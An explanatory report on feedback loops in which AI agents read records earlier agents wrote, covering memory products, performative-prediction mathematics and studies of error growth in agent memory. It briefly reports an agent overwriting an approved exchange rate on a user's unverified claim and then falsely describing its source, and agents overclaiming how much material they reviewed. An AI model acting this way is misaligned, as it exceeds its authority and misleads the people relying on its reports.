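# Feedback loops in organizations where AI agents read what earlier agents wrote

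## How agents' outputs return as inputs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, such as a search engine or an ordering system, and by reading and writing records. Companies now sell agents that write weekly reports, help close support tickets, review code and sort security alerts. Much of what these agents write is stored where other agents will find it. On Thursday, an agent may act on what another agent concluded on Monday, and the results go into the records for the following week. This creates a feedback loop, in which stored text shapes actions and those actions shape the text stored next.

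A model does not itself retain anything from one task to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. After that, each output depends on the weights and the context, which is the text the model receives when it produces the output. The context contains the instructions, the task and any records the surrounding software adds. Those records come from a store, which is any lasting place that agents write to and later read from, such as a purpose-built memory database, a wiki, a ticket system or a customer file. Most stores outgrow the context, so only some records can be included. Selecting them is called retrieval. Some systems select the newest records, while others select those closest in meaning to the task.

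Suppose a manufacturer buys a component from several suppliers. Every week, one agent summarizes each supplier's performance from the delivery log and, after the first week, its own previous summary. A purchasing agent reads the summary and moves orders away from suppliers that look unreliable. One supplier is late 10% of the time. In the first week it makes 50 deliveries, five of them late, but the first agent misreads three rescheduled deliveries as late and reports a late rate of 16%. The purchasing agent accepts this figure and shifts some orders to a competitor. The second summary will then depend partly on new deliveries, which are still late 10% of the time, and partly on the mistaken 16% figure.

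### The loop in two lines

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of how agents store and reuse information, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. In the first line, $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, such as a user's message or the output of a tool, $M_t$ is the store at that step, and $g_t$ is the agent's current goals. Retrieval, $R$, takes the store and the input and returns some of the records. The policy $\pi_\theta$, here the language model with weights $\theta$, turns the input, the retrieved records and the goals into an action $a_t$. The second line describes writing to the store. The update procedure $U$ takes the old store, the input, the action, what the environment returned afterwards ($o_t$) and any signal of success or failure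 ($r_t$), and produces the store for the next step, $M_{t+1}$.

For the purchasing agent, $x_t$ is the task of placing this week's orders, $R(M_t, x_t)$ is the summary containing the 16% figure, $a_t$ is the shift of orders, and $o_t$ is the deliveries that follow. The summarizing agent serves as $U$, so the two agents form one loop even though their only contact is through the file.

The feedback arises because $M_t$ appears in both lines. Du warns that a single bad entry can spoil many later steps. This is partly because, in a well-designed system, $U$ not only adds records but also condenses them, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. Some systems make these choices by fixed rules, such as a summary every so many turns or an expiry date for old records. Others give the model a tool for writing to the store and let it decide, and a few train the model to manage its store.

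Du also compares the store to the "belief state" in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that has to act without seeing the full state of the world. The belief state is the agent's running estimate of what it cannot see, and the agent acts on that estimate. Classical methods revise it by Bayes' rule, which determines how much weight a new observation gets. A language model that rewrites a summary has no such formula for how far fifty new deliveries should move last week's 16%, and the result may well depend on the prompt, the model and the wording of the old summary.

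The delivery log and the summary are also different kinds of record. The log is a raw record, which lists what arrived and when, without interpretation. The summary is a derived record, which an agent inferred from raw records and, from the second week on, from another derived record as well. In an example from Du, a log shows that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and an agent infers from it that the user prefers day-month-year. The new record is shorter and easier to use, but it is a general claim about a person, whereas the log lists three dated events. *Context Lake* (Jiang 2026), a position paper by an employee of a company that builds data systems for agents, makes a similar distinction and argues that agents' decisions depend on both kinds. That seems right for the purchasing agent, which could hardly reread every delivery note before each order.

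### Why organizations want the loop

An organization could break the loop by barring agents from writing to anything that agents read, but each task would then start from nothing. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that rediscovers the layout of the code every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. With stored notes, the same model avoids fixes that have already failed, without retraining. Du reports that completion on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that build on one another across several sessions, fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with only a long context replaced one that actively managed a memory.

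In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) measured how working developers responded to its coding and review agents with and without notes from earlier tasks. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the notes and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% with the notes and 75% without them. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference (p < 0.00001).

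The notes also pass from one agent to another. In GitHub's example, the review agent finds that a version number has to match in three separate files and stores that fact. The next agent that changes the number in one file can use the note to update the other two. An inexperienced developer who forgets one of the files gets a warning based indirectly on a more experienced colleague's work. The merge rate is an average over all the notes, though, so a gain of seven points is possible even if a minority of the notes are wrong and make some changes worse.

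### Four routes back into the context

Products from 2025 and 2026 feed agents' outputs back to agents as inputs in at least four ways, which differ considerably in what a person has to approve.

Shared files are the simplest way for agents' outputs to return as inputs. Notion, which makes software for shared documents and databases, sells agents that run in the background on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as the addition of a page to a database. According to Notion's *What are Custom Agents?*, they use a team's existing pages as context and can post reports, update records and hand parts of a job to one another. A ready-made version, Notion's *Weekly status reporter*, searches pages and Slack conversations for the week's news, summarizes progress, risks and decisions, and creates a new page with links to the sources. People set the instructions, the schedule and which pages the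 agents can read in advance, and they can inspect a log of each run, but they review a particular report, if at all, only after its page has been created.

Whether an agent's next run reads last week's report depends on what the agent can access. A Notion agent can read only what people open to it, but they can choose to open every page shared with the whole workspace. If a team does this and files the agent's status reports on those pages, later runs can read them, quite possibly without the team intending it. *Garbage In, Garbage Amplified*, a blog post from the technology consultancy WWT, describes a similar case with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Each week, Copilot summarizes the teams' updates and saves the summary to SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. When someone asks for the trend a month later, Copilot reads both the updates and its own summaries. The writer claims to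 have seen this happen but gives no measurements, so the post illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. AI-written files are certainly accumulating. Google, for example, offers a tool that writes up meetings and automatically saves the notes to Google Drive.

In ticket systems, the loop takes more steps. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to track IT faults, or "incidents". Its *Investigate and resolve ITSM incidents agentic workflow*, from July 2025, describes an agent that gathers similar resolved incidents and relevant help articles, generates a plan for the new incident and automatically adds the plan to the incident's work notes. ServiceNow's *Wrap-up and resolve incident agentic workflow* describes a second agentic workflow, for closing the ticket. An agent drafts the resolution notes (root cause and steps taken) from the work notes and comments, and the draft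 enters the record only after a person approves it. ServiceNow presents these as separate features, but together they form a loop, because an incident closed with such notes can be among the similar incidents the first agent gathers next time.

ServiceNow's *Resolution notes generation* posts model-written notes under the name of the person who accepted them, so a later reader may mistake them for a colleague's own account. Other ServiceNow features write or read notes with less human involvement. The *Triage cases wrap up AI agent*, from August 2026, adds a summary of the AI agents' actions to a customer case's work notes. When a new alert comes in, *Speed up alert resolution with a Now Assist analysis* searches the work notes and resolutions of past incidents and presents the strategies that people used.

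Microsoft's *Manage Customer Knowledge Management Agent* describes an agent that starts work when a service representative resolves a case. The agent compares the case with existing help articles and writes a new article if it finds a gap. Administrators can have representatives review the drafts or let the agent immediately publish any article with the status "compliant" to an audience that includes Copilot. The agent can also work through up to 100,000 old cases in a single run, which nobody can stop once it starts.

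Coding agents get their own output back as working notes and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code begins each session with an empty context, and *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways to carry knowledge between sessions. People write rules for the agent in CLAUDE.md files, while Claude uses "auto memory" to save notes on build commands, debugging findings and preferences it has inferred from corrections. Auto memory is on by default, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file load at the start of every session. Users can read, edit or delete the notes, which stay on one machine, limiting how far a bad note can spread. CLAUDE.md files reach more people because teams share them along with the code. Claude can write parts of these files too, by generating a first version from the codebase or adding a line on request.

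When one GitHub Copilot agent records a fact about a repository, the fact becomes available to everyone who uses the memory feature there. Only activity by people with write access can create such a fact, and each fact cites the lines of code that support it. Before using a fact, the agent checks those lines in the current version of the code. Facts that go unused for 28 days disappear, and the repository's owners can delete any of them sooner. Since May, when Copilot asks permission to store something, it has also shown who will be able to see it (GitHub, 2026). Checking facts against the code is a safeguard, but Copilot also writes code. If it builds a new service to match a stored convention, that service can later count as support for the convention.

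Past decisions can return as precedents. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent sorts security warnings into real attacks and false alarms and closes the false alarms by itself. An analyst who disagrees with its verdict on a suspicious email can change the verdict and give a reason. By default, the reason goes into an audit record and does not affect the agent. For the agent to use it, the analyst must choose to teach the agent, check the lesson it drew from the comment, and save that lesson to its memory. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence when a similar email arrives. Microsoft offers this for email and collaboration alerts only.

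Other vendors advertise agents that reuse past decisions with much less checking. In *Context Engine*, ServiceNow promises agents that "learn from every outcome, no manual retraining required", and describes a "Decision Graph" that takes in the outcomes that software infers were successful. Neo4j's *What are decision traces in a context graph?* gives an example in which an agent receives a refund request with the same details as an earlier one, retrieves its earlier decision, and gives the same answer. Both are sales pages, and neither includes a test of how well the method works. The refund example shows that the appeal is consistency, but the agent would also repeat a mistaken first refund.

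### How this differs from model collapse

Researchers have studied a related loop called "model collapse", in which developers train new models on text that earlier models generated, and over several generations the models lose the rarer features of the original human data. That damage is in the weights, whereas the loop through stored text leaves the weights fixed. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that memory affects an agent's behavior through what the agent retrieves, without changing the weights $\theta$. A person can therefore correct a faulty record, and the next agent to retrieve it will get the corrected text, which is impossible with a sentence a model has absorbed in training. The loop through records can also run much faster, since it needs only another round of writing and no new model. However, correcting one record does not correct the records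 already written from it. Suppose that in the third week an employee of the manufacturer finds the first summary and changes 16% to 10%. The agent has already written the second summary with the wrong figure in its context, and the third will draw on the second.

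## When errors fade, settle or grow: the mathematics

Whether the wrong 16% still matters a month later depends on how much of each new summary comes from the deliveries and how much from the previous summary. Researchers have studied a closely related loop in detail, in which an organization repeatedly retrains a statistical model on data influenced by the model's own predictions. Their results show when such a loop settles and why it can settle on a wrong answer.

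### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome they predict. A performative prediction can also make itself false. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

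Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define a predictor, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results once the organization acts on that predictor. A loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the predictor does on a case $Z$. The performative risk is the predictor's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

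$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Organizations usually cope with shifting data by retraining. They use the current predictor, collect the data that follow, fit a new predictor to those data, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

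A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin comes in two types, $X = +1$ and $X = -1$, and lands heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The forecaster predicts a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$ and tries to minimize the squared error. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best choice would be $\theta = 0.20$ if forecasts had no effect, which is a forecast of 70% heads for the first type. But announcing 70% raises the probability of heads to 72%. Retraining therefore moves $\theta$ to 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches the solution of $\theta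 = 0.2 + 0.1\theta$, which is $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.222$. At this stable point, the forecast and the frequency of heads for the first type are both 72.2%.

The optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$. The forecaster then predicts 75%, although the coin lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The forecast is less accurate as a probability, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.2000 at the optimum, 0.2006 at the stable point and 0.2020 at $\theta = 0.20$. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the two ways of reducing the loss "learning" and "steering". The optimum in the coin example involves some steering, so "optimal" here means easiest to predict well, and a manufacturer wouldn't want a supplier's record to be optimal in that sense.

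Retraining does not always settle. The condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove involves three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can shift when the predictor changes by one unit. The strong convexity $m$ is how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and so how firmly the data pin down the best predictor. The smoothness constant $L$ is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the sensitivity is below the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness:

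$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon L/m$. In the coin example this factor is 0.1, which is why three rounds were enough. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

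### Why a stable point can be a bad one

At a stable point, the data give the organization no reason to change its predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that an organization can check stability with data from its current predictor, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other predictor would have produced.

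Perdomo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between stable points and optima, and the limit shrinks as the sensitivity falls. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows with a small counterexample that this limit can be too loose to be useful. The outcome is $z = \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-L\theta z + \tfrac{m}{2}\theta^2$. With $L = m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the convergence condition holds, and each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ shrinks to zero. The performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest when $\theta$ is zero, so retraining converges to the worst predictor available. The example is contrived, but it shows that if a company's records stop changing from week to week, that is not evidence that they are right.

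### Strong feedback

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers only cases where predictions have a fairly weak influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies cases where the influence is strong. In one example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so watch time depends on both the video's quality and the prediction. Hardt writes the average outcome as $a f^* + b f_t$, where $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the prediction, such as quality; $a$ is the strength of that signal; $f_t$ is the current predictor; and $b$ is the feedback strength.

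Under squared error, the best new predictor equals the average outcome, so retraining follows a simple rule:

$$f_{t+1} = a f^* + b f_t$$

To find the fixed point, set $f_{t+1}$ and $f_t$ to the same value $f$. Then $(1-b)f = a f^*$, which gives

$$f = \frac{a}{1-b}\, f^*$$

Subtracting the fixed-point equation from the rule gives $f_{t+1} - f = b\,(f_t - f)$. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by $b$, so retraining converges from any starting point if $b$ is between $-1$ and $1$. If $b = 1$, every round adds another $a f^*$ and there is no fixed point. If $b$ is greater than 1, the gap grows with each round.

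Regularization, a standard technique that penalizes large predictions, can counteract strong feedback. Adding a penalty of $\delta f^2$ to the platform's loss divides the right-hand side of the rule by $1+\delta$. The fixed point becomes $\frac{a}{1+\delta-b} f^*$, and retraining converges if $|b| < 1+\delta$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1.5$, predictions would eventually grow by about half every round without a penalty. Setting $\delta = 3$ reduces the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.375, and the predictions settle at $0.04 f^*$.

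These predictions are far too small, but they rank the videos correctly. Hardt stresses that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. That may be enough for a platform that only needs a ranking, but the same shrinkage would turn a late rate of 10% into 0.4%. Even the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt shows that when $b$ varies, each item gets its own multiplier. If two suppliers have signals of 10 and 8, feedback strengths of 0.2 and 0.6, and no penalty, their predictions settle at 12.5 and 20, which reverses their order.

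### One-off errors and repeated biases

The same arithmetic applies to the supplier's late rate, with $b$ now standing for the weight that the summarizing agent gives to its previous summary. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements:

$$\text{next record} = (1-b)\times\text{truth} + b\times\text{previous record} + c$$

The truth is 10%, and the first summary is 16%. The constant $c$ is a writing bias of one percentage point, which the agent might add each week by counting some rescheduled deliveries as late. Because the weights on the truth and the previous record add up to one, feedback alone does not distort the final value. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ cycles, then

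$$e_t = b^t e_0 + c\,\frac{1-b^t}{1-b}$$

The first term is what remains of the original 6-point mistake. The second is what the repeated bias has built up.

| Weight on the previous summary ($b$) | What remains of the 6-point mistake after five cycles | Where the error from a 1-point bias settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.9 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 6 points | never; it grows by 1 point per cycle |

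A one-off error fades as long as $b$ is below 1, though at 0.9 it takes more than six cycles to halve. A bias repeated every cycle builds up to $1/(1-b)$ times its original size. At $b = 0.9$, a weekly bias of one point would eventually make the record wrong by ten points, but an auditor who examined a single week's work would find only one point.

Correcting a record removes a one-off error, but a repeated bias calls for a change in how the agent writes or in how much fresh evidence it uses. Suppose such a bias has pushed the record up to 20% and an employee resets it to the correct 10%. If $b$ is 0.9 and the agent keeps miscounting, the record will climb back to about 14% after five cycles. Lowering $b$ from 0.9 to 0.6 would cut the eventual error by three quarters.

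The agent could instead keep a running count of all deliveries. After six weeks it would have counted 33 late deliveries out of 300, including the three it misread in the first week, and would report 11%. The mistake still fades, but each new week has less influence than the one before. Fading can become extremely slow if most of the data added is the system's own output. Hardt derives this for language models trained on a growing pool of real and generated text. If a tenth of the text added each round is real, halving the error eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand.

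### What carries over to agents

The convergence theorems guarantee nothing about agents' text stores, which are not predictors trained to minimize a loss. A store's updates are discrete, since a note that a supplier is "often late" either stays in the file or is removed. The feedback strength need not be constant either, because an agent may copy a claim more readily when several records repeat it. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the basic theory leaves out memory, so the world responds to each predictor as if it were the first, whereas a store keeps old records beside new ones.

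For any store of records, one can still ask how much the error in the next record rises when the error in the current one rises by a point. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. Their agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions from a public benchmark. It judged each of its own answers, stored the answer with the verdict, and retrieved the four most similar cases for each new question. The agent approved 90% of its correct answers but also 76% of its wrong ones. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four retrieved cases was a wrong answer it had approved, and 61% when all four were.

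From these figures, Asadolahi and colleagues calculate that the share of approved memories that are wrong should settle at 45%. At that level, the agent gets about 49% of new questions wrong, and 45% of the answers it approves under its lenient grading are wrong. The observed share was 42%. By their formula, each extra percentage point of wrong memories adds a little under 0.4 points in the next round, so the share levels off.

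They contrast the 42% with the 28% they would expect without feedback. However, the 28% is for an agent whose retrieved memories are all sound, not one without memory. The agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 46% for the agent with memory. Under the same lenient grading, about 43% of the memoryless agent's approved answers would have been wrong. So bad memories seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of good ones, without making the agent worse than it would have been with no memory. The better evidence for feedback is that the agent was wrong more often when it retrieved wrong memories, whether the questions were easy, moderate or hard.

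The level of error also depends on whether wrong records can leave the store. *RoMeRL* (2026) analyzes a memory with a fixed number of entries that the agent keeps updating. If each update has at least a 20% chance of repairing a wrong entry, the error lasts at most five updates on average. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) models a store that deletes memories when a check finds them faulty. The final ratio of bad to good memories depends on how often the check is wrong. Both models predict a steady level of error, but many stores only add records.

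### A store with no fresh evidence

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in a store to which an agent adds its own answers and from which nothing is deleted. Each run concerned one number about an invented company, so no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten records, and in the main experiment nine of them gave a false value that differed from the true one by a single digit. At every step, the software retrieved eight records at random, asked the model a plain question about the company, and added the model's answer to the store. The prompt did not give the true value or warn of errors. Each run lasted 150 steps, and five models completed 44 runs each.

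The supplier's summaries draw on a new delivery log every week, but this agent got no new evidence. Its only information about the truth was in the store itself. In the supplier example's terms, $b$ is 1, so the arithmetic gives no reason to expect errors to fade.

Nearly all of the 220 runs fell into two groups, with 173 ending with a mostly false store and 39 ending with less than about 31% of the records false. Only eight ended between roughly 31% and 51% false, where an even spread would have put about 45. Two runs of the same model, Gemma 3 27B, show how this happens. At the first step, both retrieved seven false records out of eight. In one run the model wrote the true value anyway, and the store ended 7% false, but in the other it wrote the false value, and the store ended 99.4% false, the highest share possible when one true record can never be removed.

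Chen and colleagues explain this split with what they call the copy function, the probability that the model writes a false value given how many of the retrieved records are false. This probability rises with the number of false records, so an early lead tends to grow. When they replaced the model with a writer that ignored the store and gave the false value 30% of the time, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false. A simulation that used each model's measured copy function predicted the share of that model's runs that ended mostly false to within ten percentage points. They had to measure the function on many topics to get this accuracy. When they used only three, the simulation predicted that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68% did.

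The copy function also gives a counterpart to Hardt's threshold of $b = 1$. When false records are rare and make up a share $f$ of the store, the chance that one is among the eight retrieved is about $8f$. If the model copies a lone false record with probability $q$, the next answer is false with probability $8qf$. The false share therefore tends to rise if the model copies a lone false record more than one time in eight ($8q > 1$). Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real places and their capitals, and it correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. In stores that began 90% false, averages predicted the outcome poorly. Four of the five models wrote falsehoods at a lower rate than the starting share, so the false share should have fallen, but most of their runs still ended mostly false.

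Models are less likely to copy an error about something they already know well. When all eight retrieved records named the wrong capital, models copied the error 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. When the records were about invented companies, they always copied the error. The main experiment therefore overstates the risk for familiar facts, but it is probably a fair guide for a supplier's late rate, which no model learns in training. More capable models did not do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store.

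Outside evidence helped most when it came early. Chen and colleagues inserted 15 correct records into 150-step runs. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when these records came at the start, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 40% when they came at the end, compared with 47% without them. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same when they repeated the test with 220 runs per schedule. Early records helped more because one correct record changes a store of ten far more than a store of 150. Even 45 correct records made no difference when they all came at the end.

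Chen and colleagues tested a gate that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of the store. This backfired in stores that began mostly false, because the gate kept out corrections, and every model's store ended about 99% false. Labels showing where each record came from changed the outcome only when they also gave a clue to whether the record was true.

Most deployed systems do not retrieve records at random. Chen and colleagues also ran the loop with a common method that ranks records by their similarity to the question, and it kept returning the same eight records. Among stores that began with one false record in ten, 3% ended mostly false, compared with 53% under random retrieval. Every store that began with nine false records in ten ended mostly false.

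## What changes when agents summarize and rewrite records

The arithmetic for the supplier's late rate assumed that the summarizing agent adds the same small bias every week. But most records are sentences, not percentages, and an agent that rewrites a sentence can change a date, leave out a doubt, or make one incident sound like a habit. These errors tend to grow when agents write from earlier summaries instead of the original evidence.

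### From a delivery log to a verdict

An agent that writes a record chooses what to keep and compresses it. *Editing as Language* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to edit their own context, describes an agent that fixed a bug, then deleted four outdated copies of the function it had been editing and kept the newest one. It also shortened four search results to one-line references with file paths and line numbers. Little is lost, because a later reader can open the file at the right line. Someone reading a summary of a phone call can't recover the missing details in the same way unless somebody kept a transcript.

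If the store already has an entry on the subject, the agent may merge the new information with it. Merging puts facts from different occasions into one sentence, which can imply a connection that nobody observed. Or the agent may overwrite the entry, which leaves the next reader no older value to compare. In a test case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user pasted a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the approved rate was 0.92 and only the external Treasury feed could show a change. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol immediately had a subagent write 0.88 into the file. It then falsely told the user that the rate card reflected the "live Treasury snapshot".

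Suppose another of the manufacturer's suppliers made 20 deliveries in March. The log lists two as late, on the 9th and the 23rd, with a note that the supplier disputes the second because the warehouse had moved the time slot. One agent summarizes the log, and three others rewrite the summary for their own purposes.

| Text in the store | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| "Two late deliveries, one disputed" | Summarized the log, leaving out the dates, the total of 20 and the reason for the dispute |
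| "Two late deliveries" | Shortened the summary to fit a table of all suppliers |
| "Repeatedly late; watch delivery times" | Merged it with last year's entry, "New supplier; watch delivery times" |
| "Unreliable supplier" | Overwrote the rating "No concerns" in the purchasing brief |

Each rewrite in this invented example is easy to defend on its own. Two late deliveries do make a supplier repeatedly late, and a buyer would want to know that. But the merge makes a routine precaution with a new supplier look like a response to its lateness, and the late rate in the log is only 10%, or 5% if the supplier is right about the 23rd.

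### What an audit of agents' memories found

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) looked for such changes in 400 memories that agents had written from two public collections of long conversations. They compared each memory with the passages the agent had cited, and then also with up to 12 more that a search found earlier in the conversation. Two instances of a language model judged whether the passages supported everything in the memory, and a third settled disagreements. Human reviewers checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 96% of them.

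The citations alone were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. For about 60% of these, the wider search found the missing support, so the writer had remembered correctly but cited too little. Between 17% and 21% of all memories remained unsupported.

Some of these memories recorded a plan as a fact. One woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the agent recorded that she was "actively building" it. Others attached a duration to the wrong thing. A man mentioned that he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had been playing the piano again for about four months, and the agent recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. In another case, a man was learning to draw and was frustrated with his new phone, but the agent recorded that he was frustrated with his progress in drawing. Agents can also lose uncertainty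 when they shorten a record, because it is often expressed in a separate phrase, such as "one disputed", that is easy to cut.

Agents can also claim more about their own work than the evidence supports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files, with or without subagents. The models read more of the material when they used subagents, but when they left part of it unread, their reports still tended to mislead readers about how much they had covered. A later agent that finds "reviewed the contracts" in the store may well assume that the earlier agent reviewed all of them.

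### Why the next reader seldom notices

A distorted memory usually reads as smoothly as an accurate one. "Two late deliveries" is a fair summary of a month in which nobody disputed anything, and it is also what remains of the March entry after an agent has shortened it. If $W$ is the writing procedure and two different histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ produce the same record, then for any test $f$ that a reader applies to the record alone,

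$$W(h_1) = W(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(W(h_1)) = f(W(h_2))$$

Even a more capable reader can't tell the two histories apart, because the record no longer contains the information that distinguishes them. Liu and Zhao prove a similar result for automatic checkers. If a checker's input format omits the only relation that differs between a true memory and a false one, the checker has to give both the same score.

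The researchers also tested what happens when an agent relies on such a memory. They used 39 pairs of memories, each with a correct version and a distorted one. A model answered a question whose correct answer the distortion changed, and only the memory in its context varied. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for Gemma, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama, three models with publicly available weights. The models almost always relied on the memory when the context gave no reason to doubt it. Because the questions targeted the distortion, these figures do not estimate how often everyday tasks would fail. Removing a correct memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it, so deleting every doubtful memory would also cause failures when some of those memories were correct.

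In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), the stronger models mostly did not follow an outdated conclusion when the context also contained a current note with supporting evidence. Without that note, every model tended to follow the outdated conclusion, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points.

Access to the original conversation does not reliably stop models from storing unsupported memories. Liu and Zhao had the three models decide which memories to admit to the store, checking every claim and every connection between claims against the wider history. The models still admitted 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories. This seems to happen because the parts of a false combination are often true. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 65% to 88% of invalid memories when the history contained their plausible parts, but at most 10% when Liu and Zhao replaced those parts with irrelevant text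 of the same length.

More detailed checking can also make models reject valid memories. When the models had to verify four additional statements, all of them true, Gemma's admission rate for valid memories fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

### Summaries of summaries

Errors in the audited memories became much more common over several rounds of rewriting. Liu and Zhao tracked temporal errors, which misstate when something happened, and modality errors, which change whether it is presented as planned, uncertain or real. Among memories that Gemma had just extracted from a conversation, 8.4% had temporal errors and 15.8% had modality errors. By the fourth round, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%. For Qwen, they rose from 7.0% and 12.0% to 91.1% and 92.6%. The set of records, the writer's settings and the breadth of the citations also varied between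 rounds, so Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive. It does not establish how much of the increase came from rewriting.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) isolates the effect of repeated summarizing in a more controlled experiment. Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents given a correct statement of them nearly always did well. In the main test, eight agents played one life each in turn. Each agent received a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor and wrote a new one for its successor. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything.

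All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent played about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life, and the other two did worse. Liu then changed only what the writer of each note could see. Besides its own game and the previous note, the writer could now read the full record of all earlier lives, but its note to the next player was still limited to 300 characters.

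On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost the most points, access to the record raised its average score in the last four lives from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5. The single agent with full memory scored 4.24, so this access recovered 70% of the loss. The equivalent figures were 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the games with the largest losses probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%.

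Most of the damage in this experiment came from omission. Many facts were missing from late notes because a rule that takes several lives to work out looks like a meaningless detail in any one of them. Only about 5% of the facts in those notes were wrong, but once an agent had written a wrong fact, its successor often repeated it. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated wrong facts 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra repeated them 49% of the time and corrected them 20% of the time. In the remaining cases, the wrong fact presumably dropped out of the note.

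Asking writers to revise the inherited note, mark what they had verified or keep a ledger of open questions made little difference. Longer notes helped. With 1,500-character notes, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.83 on its ten worst games, slightly more than with 300-character notes and the full record. Liu suggests that longer notes have room for observations as well as conclusions. The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work. But the supplier example has the same structure, since an agent that saw only "Repeatedly late" could not have included the dispute from the March log in its purchasing brief.

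### Editing whole documents

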